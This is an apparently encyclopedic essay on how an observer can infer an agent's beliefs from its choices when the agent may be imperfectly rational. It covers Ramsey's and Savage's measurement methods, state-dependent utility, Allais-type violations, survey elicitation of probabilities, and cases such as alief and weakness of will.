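# Inferring what an agent believes from its behaviour when the agent is imperfectly rational

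## The problem of working back from behaviour to belief

Inferring belief from behaviour means working out what an agent takes to be true by watching what the agent does. People do this every day, as when a driver sees a pedestrian step off the kerb without looking up and concludes that the pedestrian thinks the road is clear. Philosophers of mind and decision theorists ask what could justify such conclusions, and economists and computer scientists have built statistical methods for inferring attitudes from long records of choices. They all face the difficulty that an act comes from beliefs and desires together, and quite often from a mistake as well, so a single piece of behaviour usually has several explanations, each involving a different belief.

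### Belief, desire and the numbers attached to them

"Belief" has a broader meaning in this literature than in ordinary talk. Mandelbaum and Ballarini's *Belief* (2025), in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, defines it as the attitude we have when we regard something as true, so a person believes that 2 + 2 = 4. A person can hold a belief without thinking about it at the time. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous but rarely has occasion to think so. His belief is a standing one, and it becomes "occurrent" only when it comes to mind.

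A disposition is what an agent would do in given circumstances, whether or not those circumstances ever arise. Salt in a dry jar is still disposed to dissolve in water. On the most widely held theory, desires are dispositions too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes a version in which wanting a yellow mango means being disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to get one. A woman who has run out of mangoes can want one all afternoon and do nothing about it, because she does not feel like going to the shop.

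Both attitudes come in degrees, and decision theory puts numbers on them. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for certainty that something is so, 0 for certainty that it is not, and 0.5 for complete indecision. A utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome, and it can be negative. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* combines the two in the case of a mushroom that is either a delicious paddy straw or a poisonous death cap. The finder has credence 0.8 that it is a paddy straw. Eating a paddy straw has utility +1, eating a death cap −100, and going hungry −1. The expected utility (EU) of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credences:

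EU(eat) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2

EU(don't eat) = 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−1) = −1

Suppose an agent who always picks an act with the greatest expected utility (a maximiser) finds a mushroom and leaves it where it is. An observer might conclude that the agent believed it was a death cap, when the agent was 80 percent confident that it was good to eat.

Schwarz uses "utility" to cover everything that motivates the agent, from bodily cravings to moral principles, so it is not a measure of wealth or selfish advantage. In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers grants that the belief-desire picture gets much right about decisions, but he thinks it misses the role of pleasure and displeasure in nearly all of them.

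### An umbrella left at home

A woman leaves for work without her umbrella, and a neighbour wants to know what she believes about the weather. Suppose that staying dry without carrying the umbrella has utility 0, that carrying it lowers her utility by 1 whether or not it rains, and that getting wet lowers her utility by c. Her credence in rain is p, and she is sure that the umbrella would keep her dry. Taking it then has expected utility −1. Leaving it has expected utility −(p × c), because without it she gets wet only if it rains. If she maximises expected utility, she leaves the umbrella when p × c is below 1, takes it when p × c is above 1, and may do either when p × c is exactly 1.

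Setting the disutility of carrying the umbrella to 1 only fixes the unit. The choice depends on how bad getting wet is compared with carrying, and a ranking of the outcomes doesn't determine that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes a walker who puts the probability of rain at 0.6 and ranks being dry without an umbrella above being dry with one, and both above being wet. If those outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, the expected utility is 5 for taking the umbrella and 4 for leaving it. If the utilities are 8, 4 and 2, the ranking is the same, but the expected utility is 4 for taking it and 4.4 for leaving it. With carrying set to 1, this change lowers c, the disutility of getting wet, from 2 to 1.5, and p × c from 1.2 to 0.9.

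At least three quite different women could have walked past the neighbour's window.

| Who left the umbrella | Credence in rain (p) | Cost of getting wet (c) | p × c | What a maximiser would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doubter | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | Leave it |
| The hardy walker | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | Leave it |
| The forgetful walker | 0.8 | 4 | 3.2 | Take it |

The doubter hates getting wet but thinks the day will probably stay dry, while the hardy walker expects rain and hardly minds getting wet. A low credence in rain can make up for a strong aversion to getting wet, and an observer can infer only the product of the two from each woman's choice. Observing more choices need not help. Suppose the umbrella's weight varied from day to day, so that carrying it was a greater burden on some days than on others. Both women would take it whenever the burden was below 0.8 and leave it whenever the burden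 was above 0.8, so their choices would match every morning of the year. Any credence above 0 is consistent with these choices, because some strength of aversion would bring the product to 0.8.

To tell the doubter from the hardy walker, the neighbour needs to see a choice in which rain matters for some reason other than getting wet. The doubter might water her garden before setting out and the hardy walker might not, but then the neighbour has to know how much each of them cares about her plants. Prior knowledge of the desire does help. If the neighbour knows that a soaking has a disutility of 4 for the woman, and that she is a maximiser, he can infer from the umbrella left in the hall that her credence in rain is at most 0.25. If the disutility is only 1, he can infer nothing about her credence, because leaving the umbrella is then acceptable whatever her credence is.

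Economists call this a problem of identification. A quantity is identifiable if the available evidence, given the stated assumptions, fixes it uniquely. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) review models of people who make a series of choices, each of which affects the situation they face next, and compare the number of unknowns with the number of facts that behaviour supplies. With just two situations and two possible acts, their formula gives 11 unknowns for the person's rewards, expectations and patience, while a complete record of behaviour supplies 2 numbers. The missing information has to come from outside that record. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues, who worked out what servers believed about the effect of serve direction on their chances of winning a game. They could do so because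 nobody seriously doubts that a server wants to win the game, so they could count a win as 1 and a loss as 0. They still had to restrict the form that the beliefs could take.

Philosophers met the same trade-off when they tried to define belief by behaviour alone. The standard objection to defining the belief that it will rain as a disposition to take an umbrella is that only people who also think umbrellas keep the water off, and who do not want to get wet, have that disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this objection to Roderick Chisholm's work of 1957. Nor can one define desire first and then use it to define belief, because the mango definition of desire already mentions what the agent believes. Robert Stalnaker's definition, which appears in *Defending the motivational theory of desire*, also relies on belief, since it defines a desire as a disposition to act in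 ways that would tend to bring the desired thing about if one's beliefs were true.

### What mistakes add

The forgetful walker poses a different problem. She expects rain and would hate to get wet. Given her beliefs and preferences, a walk without the umbrella is more than three times as bad as a walk with it, but she forgot to take it. Her belief about the rain was a standing one, like Harry's about ties, and nothing at the door brought it to mind. If the neighbour had shouted "Looks like rain!", she would have gone back inside, whereas the hardy walker would have agreed and kept walking.

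Knowing an agent's preferences helps us infer her beliefs if she maximises expected utility, but can mislead us if she doesn't. Suppose a woman leaves her umbrella at home although her credence in rain is 0.8. A neighbour who knows that she finds a soaking four times as bad as carrying an umbrella, and who assumes that she maximises, will infer that her credence is 0.25 or less. If the neighbour drops that assumption and puts nothing in its place, her behaviour fits any credence and any degree of dislike for getting wet. A longer record of her behaviour does not necessarily help, a point that *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) makes about preferences. The neighbour could ask her, but people also have reasons for what they say or keep quiet about, as a Muscovite who thought Stalin's purges wrong did in 1937, so her answer would need interpreting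 too.

Nobody should expect real people to be maximisers. Expected utility theory is in the first place an account of how people should choose, and as an account of how they do choose it makes faulty predictions in many real-life situations, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges. An agent is imperfectly rational if it sometimes fails to believe or act as its evidence, beliefs and desires call for. Bad luck does not count. A woman who trusts a good forecast of sunshine, leaves her umbrella and gets drenched has a false belief, but her reasoning was in order. The failures that do count are of several kinds:

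- A slip is an act that goes astray between intention and execution, as when she reaches into the stand for the umbrella and comes away with a walking stick.
- Weakness of will, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) defines it, is acting freely and intentionally against one's own judgement of what would be best overall.
- Inattention is what befell the forgetful walker, whose belief and desire were both in place but did not come to mind when she needed them.
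- Inconsistent beliefs cannot all be true, and she may act on one in the morning, when she cancels a picnic because of the rain, and on another an hour later, when she hangs out the washing.
- Limited memory and computation mean that she cannot store everything she has learned or work out everything that follows from it.

Limits on computation affect experts too. In 1980 the Nobel laureate John Harsanyi considered a measure that passes only if all 1,000 eligible voters turn out for it, and wrongly argued that voters who care only about the common good will turn out only if they are reasonably sure the other 999 will. Schwarz shows that if voting reduces welfare by 1 unit and the measure would add more than 1,000, a credence of 0.001 that everyone else will vote is enough. An observer who reasoned as Harsanyi did would see such a voter at the polls and infer that she was reasonably sure of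 the others, when she may not be.

Ordinary observers explain behaviour in several ways without being prompted. In an experiment reported in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Evans and colleagues asked people to write explanations of an agent's behaviour on two occasions when it could choose between places to eat. The subjects knew nothing beforehand about the agent's tastes or whether its beliefs were accurate. Some wrote that the agent did not know a donut store was open, some that it wrongly thought a noodle shop was open, and some that it preferred one donut store to the other. Explanations by false belief or by preference did better than explanations by time inconsistency, meaning a tendency to abandon one's own plans when the time comes to act. Evans and colleagues attribute this to the behaviour being fairly unlikely even for a time-inconsistent agent.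 The experiment concerns which explanations people find natural, and people could agree on a wrong one.

### Finding out what someone believes, and whether there is a fact to find

We have so far assumed that the woman believes something about the rain and that the neighbour lacks the evidence to say what. Another question is whether there is any fact about her belief beyond what the best interpretation ascribes to her, where an interpretation assigns her beliefs and desires to make sense of her behaviour. The two questions are easily confused because both arise when several interpretations fit the same acts. Nearly everyone agrees that acting as though it will rain is good evidence of believing that it will. People disagree about whether an overall disposition to act that way amounts to having the belief or is only an outward sign of it.

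The moral philosopher R. M. Hare held that a person's acts are more than the best evidence of her judgements about what she ought to do. On his view, if she was able to take the umbrella and did not, it follows that she did not genuinely judge that she ought to take it, whatever she says afterwards.

W. V. O. Quine took a similarly strong line about the meaning of words. He held that rival translations of a speaker's language can fit everything the speaker is disposed to say, and he concluded that there is no determinate meaning to discover, not just that it is hard to discover. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes his scepticism as "not epistemological but constitutive". His conclusion needs a further premise, that there is nothing in meaning beyond what overt behaviour in observable circumstances can supply. Someone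 who rejects this premise can accept that the translations fit all the behaviour equally well and still hold that one of them is correct. Similarly, Rawat and Rust show that an observer can't settle what a person expects from the person's choices, but it would take a premise like Quine's to conclude that the person has no definite expectations.

Beliefs may still be hard to find out even if there is nothing to belief beyond the best interpretation. That interpretation has to fit everything the woman would do, but the neighbour has seen only one morning. Even on this view, the doubter and the hardy walker have different beliefs, because they would respond differently to a bet on rain, even if nobody ever offers them one.

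The forgetful walker is a harder case. She left without an umbrella, as though the day would be dry, yet she would have said "yes" if asked whether it was going to rain. If we say she expected rain, we have to add a lapse to explain why she left the umbrella behind. If we say she did not expect it, at least while she stood at the door, we have to explain away the answer she would have given. If some further fact settles the question, such as what her memory held at the time, then one of these interpretations is mistaken, even if no one can tell which. Otherwise, what she believed depends on how readily a good interpretation may attribute an agent's behaviour to error.

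## Measuring belief in a perfectly rational agent

Suppose the woman with the umbrella is perfectly rational, meaning that she has a credence in everything that bears on her choices, her credences obey the laws of probability, and she always maximises expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes it as standard thinking that such an agent's beliefs and desires completely determine what she chooses. The woman's neighbour wants to infer her beliefs and desires from her choices. He could learn only the product p × c from the umbrella, but now he can offer her any bets he likes.

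### Ramsey's method

To work out the woman's credences from her bets, the neighbour has to know how much she wants the prizes. To find that out, he has to watch her take risks, but the risks she takes depend on her credences. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, solved this problem in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". He started with a proposition whose credence an observer can recognise as 0.5 before knowing any utilities.

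It has to be a proposition that the agent does not care about in itself. Ramsey called such propositions ethically neutral, though they need have nothing to do with ethics. "This coin will land heads" is a good candidate, because the woman is presumably just as happy with a world in which it lands heads as with one that differs only in that it lands tails. "My team will win tonight" is a bad one, since a prize might please her more after a win. The neighbour now takes two prizes that she does not value equally, say a weekend in Paris and nothing at all. He offers her Paris on heads and nothing on tails, or nothing on heads and Paris on tails. If she does not mind which she gets, then her credence q in heads satisfies

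q × u(Paris) + (1 − q) × u(nothing) = q × u(nothing) + (1 − q) × u(Paris)

where u stands for utility. This simplifies to (2q − 1) × (u(Paris) − u(nothing)) = 0. The two utilities differ, so q must be 0.5.

The neighbour can now use the coin to build a scale of utility. He assigns 0 to getting nothing and 1 to Paris. These values are arbitrary, like the zero and the size of a degree on a thermometer. Then he looks for a prize such that she is indifferent between having it for certain and tossing the coin for Paris or nothing. If that prize is dinner at a restaurant, dinner has utility 0.5. If she is indifferent between a book and a toss for dinner or nothing, the book has utility 0.25. He can keep halving the gaps to place prizes on the scale as precisely as he likes.

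Finally, he turns to the rain. He offers her Paris if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it doesn't, and he looks for the prize she would accept in exchange. If it is the book, her credence p in rain satisfies p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = 0.25, so p is 0.25. More generally, if she is indifferent between having A for certain and having B if it rains and C if it stays dry, then

p = (u(A) − u(C)) / (u(B) − u(C)).

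The neighbour should get the same answer whichever prizes he uses. If he got a different figure using dinner and a box of chocolates than using a trip to Paris and nothing, she would not be the perfectly rational agent he assumed. Chateauneuf, Maccheroni and Zank, in *A Separation of Utility and Beliefs through Betting Consistency*, build a measurement method on a similar check. If a prize lies midway between two others in bets on one event, they require it to lie midway between them in bets on a different event too.

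Ramsey needed enough prizes that one always exists at the right point on the scale, and at least one ethically neutral proposition. Critics have doubted that anyone is indifferent to any proposition in this strict sense. Elliott, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, describes Ramsey's theorem as somewhat incomplete and proves a similar one that does not rely on ethically neutral propositions.

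### Savage's theorem

In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage gave the approach its best-known form. Savage's result is a representation theorem: it shows that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses exactly as if maximising expected utility with particular credences and utilities. He described each choice in terms of states, such as rain and dry weather, and outcomes, such as getting wet. An act assigns an outcome to every state. The agent ranks all such acts, including many that nobody could perform, and Savage assumed roughly the following about the ranking:

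- She can compare any two acts, and if she prefers f to g and g to h, she prefers f to h.
- If two acts have the same outcome in some state, it does not matter to her ranking of them what that shared outcome is.
- She ranks outcomes in the same order whichever state she gets them in.
- If she would rather stake one prize on rain than on a win for her team, she would rather stake any other prize on rain too.
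- She is not indifferent between all outcomes, and she can divide the states so finely that changing what an act yields in one tiny part never reverses a definite preference.

Savage proved that if her preferences satisfy these axioms, there is exactly one probability function P, and a utility function u that is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, such that for any acts f and g

she weakly prefers f to g if and only if Σ P(s) × u(f(s)) ≥ Σ P(s) × u(g(s)).

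Here f(s) is the outcome of f in state s, and the sums run over all the states. With infinitely many states, as in Savage's proof, integrals replace the sums. "Weakly prefers" means she likes f at least as much as g.

Unlike Ramsey, Savage measured credences before utilities. Say a bag holds tickets numbered 1 to 100, and the woman thinks each is equally likely to be drawn. If she is indifferent between winning a prize if it rains and winning the same prize if a ticket from 1 to 30 is drawn, her credence in rain is 0.3. The neighbour does not need to know how much she wants the prize, as long as she wants it.

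The axioms require a person's preferences to be consistent, and very little else. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) points out that they place no restriction on what she expects, so her expectations need not be correct. A woman who is almost certain that it rains only on Tuesdays can satisfy all the axioms. This helps the neighbour, because he can measure her credences without assuming that they are sensible.

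### When a pound is worth more in the rain

Savage's uniqueness claim requires u to assign an outcome the same utility in every state. Suppose Anna and Bella are perfectly rational and bet only for small sums of money. Anna has credence 0.5 in rain, and x pounds have utility x for her in any weather. Bella has credence 0.2 in rain. She takes taxis when it rains, so money matters more to her then, and x pounds have utility 2.5x for her in the rain and 0.625x when it is dry.

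| | Anna | Bella |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in rain | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Utility of £x in the rain | x | 2.5x |
| Utility of £x in the dry | x | 0.625x |
| Expected utility of £r if it rains and £d if it is dry | 0.5r + 0.5d | 0.2 × 2.5r + 0.8 × 0.625d = 0.5r + 0.5d |

The two women put the same value on every bet, so they will make the same choices however many bets the neighbour offers. For any credence q strictly between 0 and 1, not just 0.2, he can multiply Anna's utilities in the rain by 0.5/q and her utilities in the dry by 0.5/(1 − q), and the result will fit her choices perfectly. As with the umbrella, he can infer only the product of credence and utility. He can rule out her being certain that it will rain or certain that it won't, but no other credence.

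Bella satisfies all of Savage's axioms, because she has the same preferences as Anna and Anna satisfies them. One axiom requires a person to rank outcomes in the same order in every state. Someone who prefers soup to ice cream in the rain and ice cream to soup in the sun violates it, but Bella doesn't, since she prefers more money to less whatever the weather. The theorem therefore gives both women a credence of 0.5, which is right for Anna and wrong for Bella. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, says this difficulty calls into question whether choice data can reveal beliefs at all.

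Larger stakes make the problem more serious. In 1971 the economist Robert Aumann described to Savage a man whose beloved wife faces a dangerous operation. The man may think she is no more likely to survive than a fair coin is to land heads, yet much prefer to bet $100 on her survival than on the coin, because the money would be worth nothing to him if she died. An observer who inferred his beliefs from his bets alone would overestimate how likely he thinks she is to survive.

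One defence is to describe the outcomes more fully, so that Bella's prize is "ten pounds when one needs a taxi" rather than "ten pounds". But Savage's agent has to rank acts that assign any outcome to any state, so Bella would need a view about getting ten pounds when she needs a taxi because of the rain, on a day when it does not rain. The observer also has to decide which prizes keep their value from state to state, and the credence he infers depends on that decision. Suppose Anna's credence in rain is 0.5, and he pays her in vouchers that an ice-cream stall will redeem for £4 on a dry day and £1 on a wet one. She will be indifferent between four vouchers if it rains and one voucher if it doesn't, since each comes to £4. If he assumes a voucher is worth the same to her whatever the weather, he will conclude that 4p = 1 − p, and that her credence in rain is 0.2. He could find this mistake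 by checking the vouchers' redemption values, but there are no such published values for what a pound is worth to Bella in the rain.

Anna and Bella would have different preferences if the weather were part of the prize. If a fair coin decided the weather, with rain on heads and a dry day on tails, and each woman could choose to receive £10 on either heads or tails, Anna would be indifferent. Bella would choose heads, because £10 adds 25 to her utility in the rain and only 6.25 on a dry day. Ramsey's essay allows such comparisons, because he required the prizes in the final step to be complete courses of events, which include whether the proposition is true. But no coin decides the weather, so the neighbour cannot offer this bet and can only ask Bella what she would prefer.

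Baccelli (2017), in *Do Bets Reveal Beliefs?*, argues that every complete solution to the problem relies on preferences that go beyond choices. Other writers have looked for cases in which the agent can influence the event. For example, a homeowner can buy insurance against fire and can also pay for smoke alarms. From what she spends to make a fire less likely, we can learn something about how bad she thinks a fire would be, with or without a payout. Writers had come to treat such influence as the only solution, but Baccelli rejects that view in the later paper.

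### The same preferences with a different rule

Anna and Bella both maximise expected utility. In 2000 the philosopher Lyle Zynda argued that even describing an agent this way is the observer's choice, because the same preferences also fit a different belief function combined with a different decision rule.

Let p be the credence that Savage's theorem gives for some proposition, and let b = 9p + 1, which runs from 1 to 10. If p is 0.2 for rain, then b is 2.8 for rain and 8.2 for no rain. These add up to 11, but b for "it will either rain or not" is 10, so b breaks the rule that the probabilities of exclusive alternatives add up. Now imagine an agent who really has degrees of belief b, and who decides by subtracting 1 from each, dividing by 9, multiplying by the utilities and adding the results. She will make the same choices as an expected utility maximiser with credences p. Savage's theorem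 does not exclude her, because it proves only that p is unique among probability functions combined with the rule of maximising expected utility, and she has neither probabilistic beliefs nor that rule.

It seems fair to reply that b is just p on another scale, as Fahrenheit is Celsius on another scale. *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Meacham and Weisberg, 2011) gives an example for which that reply seems less fair. Its function, 1/(1 − p) − 2, turns credences of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 into −0.75, 0 and 3, and certainty into infinity. The steps from 0.2 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 0.8 are equal on the ordinary scale, but on the new one the upper step is four times the lower. Anyone who holds that both scales describe the same state of mind has to give up the idea that there is a fact about how large those steps are.

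Zynda held that only what all the rival representations share is real, namely the order in which the agent ranks propositions by likelihood. On this view, we can say that the woman thinks rain is more likely than snow, but not that she thinks it is much more likely. We also cannot say that one woman is more confident of rain than another, so we can no longer describe the doubter and the hardy walker in the umbrella example as having different credences in the same proposition.

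Meacham and Weisberg think this gives up too much. People hardly need to deliberate when choosing whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien. They would take a little longer to choose between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one, presumably because those credences are closer together. Without comparing credences between people, it is also hard to explain why one person assents to a claim and another does not.

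The philosopher David Christensen proposed linking credence and preference by a norm, on which someone more confident of B than of A ought to prefer a prize that depends on B to the same prize depending on A. The woman in our example is perfectly rational, so she will comply, but the neighbour can learn only the order of her credences from her preferences, because p, b and the stranger function all put propositions in the same order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* grants that the rival readings are possible but holds that inference to the best explanation favours the expected utility one. This is reasonable for b, since an agent with b would add 1 to everything and then take it away again. It helps less with Bella, because her taxis are an ordinary explanation. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* treats such cases separately on the related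 ground that representations can determine the same preferences without all being psychologically equivalent.

### People who break the axioms

So far the agent has satisfied Savage's axioms. Meacham and Weisberg object that real people do not, and their main evidence is a pattern of choice named after Maurice Allais. Many people would rather have £1 million for certain than a gamble with a 10 percent chance of £5 million, an 89 percent chance of £1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10 percent chance of £5 million to an 11 percent chance of £1 million. Let £0 have utility 0, £1 million utility M and £5 million utility F. The first preference requires M > 0.10F + 0.89M, and so 0.11M > 0.10F. The second requires 0.10F > 0.11M, so no values of M and F satisfy both. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky confirmed the pattern in 1979 with their own versions of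 the choices. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had already found that people reliably reverse their preferences between bets, which suggests that they violate transitivity too.

Many people will drive across town to pay $40 for groceries instead of $50, but not to pay $2,285 for a computer instead of $2,295, although the drive saves $10 either way. Meacham and Weisberg object to saying that these shoppers get so much pleasure from a bargain that they are maximising expected utility after all. They argue that utility would then be merely "the residue of preference once belief is factored out", and the claim that people maximise it would be trivial. We would also lose the distinction between what the shopper wants and what gets in the way of her pursuing it.

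Defenders can make the weaker claim that people come close to satisfying the axioms, and that the credences and utilities in the theorem come close to theirs. According to Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation*, David Lewis also described people by credence and utility functions, but thought that people fit such models only roughly. Meacham and Weisberg reply that other theories at the same level of abstraction, such as Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, predict people's preferences better. They add that an approximate link no longer gives the precise account of credence that made the theorem attractive. A more cautious defender might say only that if our preferences did satisfy the axioms, the theorem would describe our credences correctly. Evidence about actual people can neither refute nor support this claim, and the claim leaves open what anyone's credences are now.

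Defining "credence" as whatever number the theorem yields would leave most people with no credences, because most people break the axioms. It would also leave the neighbour's question about the rain unanswered. The definition can't be defended as an improvement on the everyday notion, as a chemist might improve on the everyday notion of salt, because a good replacement should apply to most of the same cases.

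Even someone who satisfies the axioms perfectly may not have the beliefs that the theorem attributes to him. In an example from Meacham and Weisberg, Sherlock Holmes is an expected utility maximiser until a blow to the head gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and is confident that a certain plan would do it, yet he prefers a plan that keeps her safe, and acts accordingly. Because his preferences are the same, the theorem still yields the credences he had before the blow.

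A reader may doubt that such a mind is possible. Even if it is, Holmes is no longer rational, so he is no counterexample to Ramsey's method as applied to our ideal woman, whom we assumed to act on her beliefs. But the neighbour cannot test that assumption by watching her choose, because Holmes would pass every such test. Meacham and Weisberg compare him to a cash machine, which we can represent as a bank teller with a tireless work ethic. In the mathematical framework of *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), a theorist knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs, and looks for a goal and a set of beliefs that would make its behaviour optimal. Every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial, and there are generally many.

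Some philosophers conclude that decision theory should start with beliefs rather than preferences. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, wants to justify credences by their closeness to the truth and then derive from them what an agent should prefer. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) made a similar point about how people think, which is that a person bets on a team because he believes it will win and does not learn what he believes by noticing how he bets.

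### Asking for the number

Economists who study real choices have usually filled the gap by assuming that people have "rational expectations", meaning that their credences match the true probabilities given the information they have. This is a far stronger requirement than Savage's, and it leaves only preferences to infer. Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, thinks the assumption is usually implausible. Labour economists disagree about how much a year of schooling adds to a person's earnings, and Manski asks why teenagers should be expected to know. The assumption can also lead researchers to infer the wrong preferences. If students ignore their own ability when they predict their earnings, a researcher who assumes that they take it into account may wrongly conclude that they do not care about earnings.

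Manski illustrates the general problem with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, in which case neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had taken this as evidence that they value fairness. Manski considers proposers with two kinds of utility. Some care only about their own payoff, while for others utility is their own payoff multiplied by the other player's. Each kind may have any of three expectations about how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer. If the sum is $12, they maximise expected utility with these offers:

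| What the proposer expects | Cares only about own payoff | Cares about both payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of acceptance rises from 1/2 at $0 to 1 at $6 | $3 | $6 |
| Chance rises from 0 at $0 to 1 at $6 | $6 | $6 |
| Chance rises from 0 at $0 to 1 at $12 | $6 | $8 |

Four of the six types offer an even split, and two of those four are entirely selfish. A selfish proposer with the expectation in the bottom row has a one-in-two chance of keeping $6 if he offers half, which is worth $3 on average. If he offers only $4, he has a one-in-three chance of keeping $8, which is worth about $2.67.

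Manski's remedy is to ask people for their probabilities. Economists long resisted this because they trusted what people do over what they say, but since the early 1990s large surveys have asked respondents for, say, the percent chance that they will lose their job in the next year. People answer such questions as willingly as traditional attitude questions, and they use the whole scale from 0 to 100. Numbers are also clearer than phrases like "fairly likely", which mean different things to different people. As early as 1966 the economist Thomas Juster found that people's stated probabilities of buying a car or a household appliance predicted their purchases better than their yes-or-no intentions did.

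Asking people for their credences also requires assumptions, which Manski (2017) sets out in *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations*. People must have definite credences, report them accurately, and keep what they believe separate from what they hope or fear. The evidence that people have definite credences is mixed. Manski and Francesca Molinari asked 552 Americans for their chance of living to 75, and then asked whether the answer was exact. Just over half, 288, said they had rounded or approximated. Of these, 248 said they had a range in mind, with an average width of 17.6 percentage points. It seems that many of these people had no single number to report. An answer of 50 percent can also mean that the respondent has no idea.

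Hopes and fears may also affect the answers. In a 1994 survey, men on average put their chance of being burgled in the coming year at 16 percent and women at 17 percent, though 5 percent of the men and 3 percent of the women had been burgled in the previous year. Their answers may have reflected how much they dreaded a burglary as well as how likely they thought it was. But the respondents were not similarly pessimistic about losing their jobs or health insurance, and Manski leaves the explanation open. They may have had a false belief about crime and reported it accurately.

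Paying Anna and Bella for accurate answers, with a larger reward the closer the stated probability comes to what happens, would not show that their credences differ. Each answer would pay one sum if it rained and another if it stayed dry, so choosing an answer would amount to choosing a bet, and the two women choose the same bets. If the payments made 0.5 the best answer for Anna, it would also be the best answer for Bella, whose credence is 0.2. Without payment, Bella can say 0.2, but the neighbour has to take her word for it.

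## People who act against what they believe

People sometimes mean what they say and yet behave for months or years as though something else were true. So if the neighbour takes Bella's word for her credence in rain, he could be wrong about the belief she acts on even if she answers sincerely. An observer who knows both what such people say and what they do has to decide what they believe. Philosophers have argued about this mostly through a handful of examples.

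### Five people

Juliet is a white philosophy professor in Eric Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010). She has studied the research on race and intelligence, concluded that the races are equally intelligent, and often argued for this in public. Yet when she looks round the room on the first day of term, the black students never look bright to her. An insightful comment from one of them surprises her more than the same comment from a white or Asian student would, although her black students make such comments just as often. The bias affects her marking, and it would affect her choice of an office manager. She may know all this and try to correct it, but she can't monitor herself constantly.

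Schwitzgebel also describes Ben, who reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month. He realises at once that he will need another route. The next morning he drives towards the bridge anyway, and remembers the email only when he sees the bridge. The day after, he does it again. He also forgets to allow extra time, and he gets his wife to collect the dry cleaning although his new route goes past the cleaner's.

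*Managing Mismatch Between Belief and Behavior* (Tumulty, 2014) describes Frances, whose close friend Harry cares a great deal about having his birthday remembered. If someone had asked her during the winter for the date of his birthday, she would have said 13 April. In early April she would have given the same answer, then exclaimed that she had totally forgotten. But nobody asks, she is overwhelmed with work, and she lets the day pass without calling him or giving him a present.

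The Grand Canyon Skywalk is a glass-floored walkway that extends 70 feet from the canyon's rim, about 4,000 feet up. A reporter saw a woman there clutching the glass side with one hand and a security guard's arm with the other. Gendler (2008), in *Alief and Belief*, argues that nobody would willingly step onto such a platform with the slightest doubt about its stability. The woman trembled even though she was sure the floor would hold.

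Finally, a smoker thinks it over and concludes that she ought to quit. That evening she searches her bag for a loose cigarette and lights it, though nobody is forcing her and she remembers her conclusion. This is weakness of will, and the belief she acts against is about what she ought to do, whereas Ben's is about a bridge.

### Belief as sincere judgement

Tamar Gendler and Aaron Zimmerman hold that people like these believe what they sincerely judge to be true, so Juliet believes that the races are equally intelligent and Ben believes that the bridge is closed. The argument assumes that beliefs respond to evidence, since we hold them because we think them true and would give them up if we found good reason to. Juliet reached her judgement by reading the research and would presumably change it if the research changed, but her flashes of surprise have persisted despite all the evidence against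 them. So her judgement is her belief, and the surprise must come from something else.

Zimmerman also appeals to how we criticise people. It would be odd to call Ben ignorant or to try to convince him by argument that the bridge is closed, as we might with someone who thought it was open. Mandelbaum reports that Zimmerman also uses how automatic an action is as a guide to attributing belief, since belief plays a smaller part in more automatic actions. An observer who followed this rule would give much more weight to what Ben says when he plans his journey than to a turn he takes while thinking about something else.

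Gendler calls the "something else" alief. An alief is a mental state that associates a representation with a feeling and a readiness to act, so that one stimulus sets off all three. On the Skywalk, the sight of the drop sets off fear and a readiness to retreat. Gendler puts part of the content as "Not a safe place to be! Get off!!" Other animals have aliefs too, and our aliefs need not agree with our beliefs.

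Gendler first rules out more familiar explanations. The visitor isn't deceiving anyone, including herself, because she will readily say that the floor is safe. She isn't gambling either, as she would be in Russian roulette. If she had forgotten that the floor was solid, she would do something more dramatic than hesitate. Gendler once left her wallet at home and borrowed cash from a friend. While telling the friend that she didn't have her wallet, she began rooting through her bag for it so that she could put the money in.

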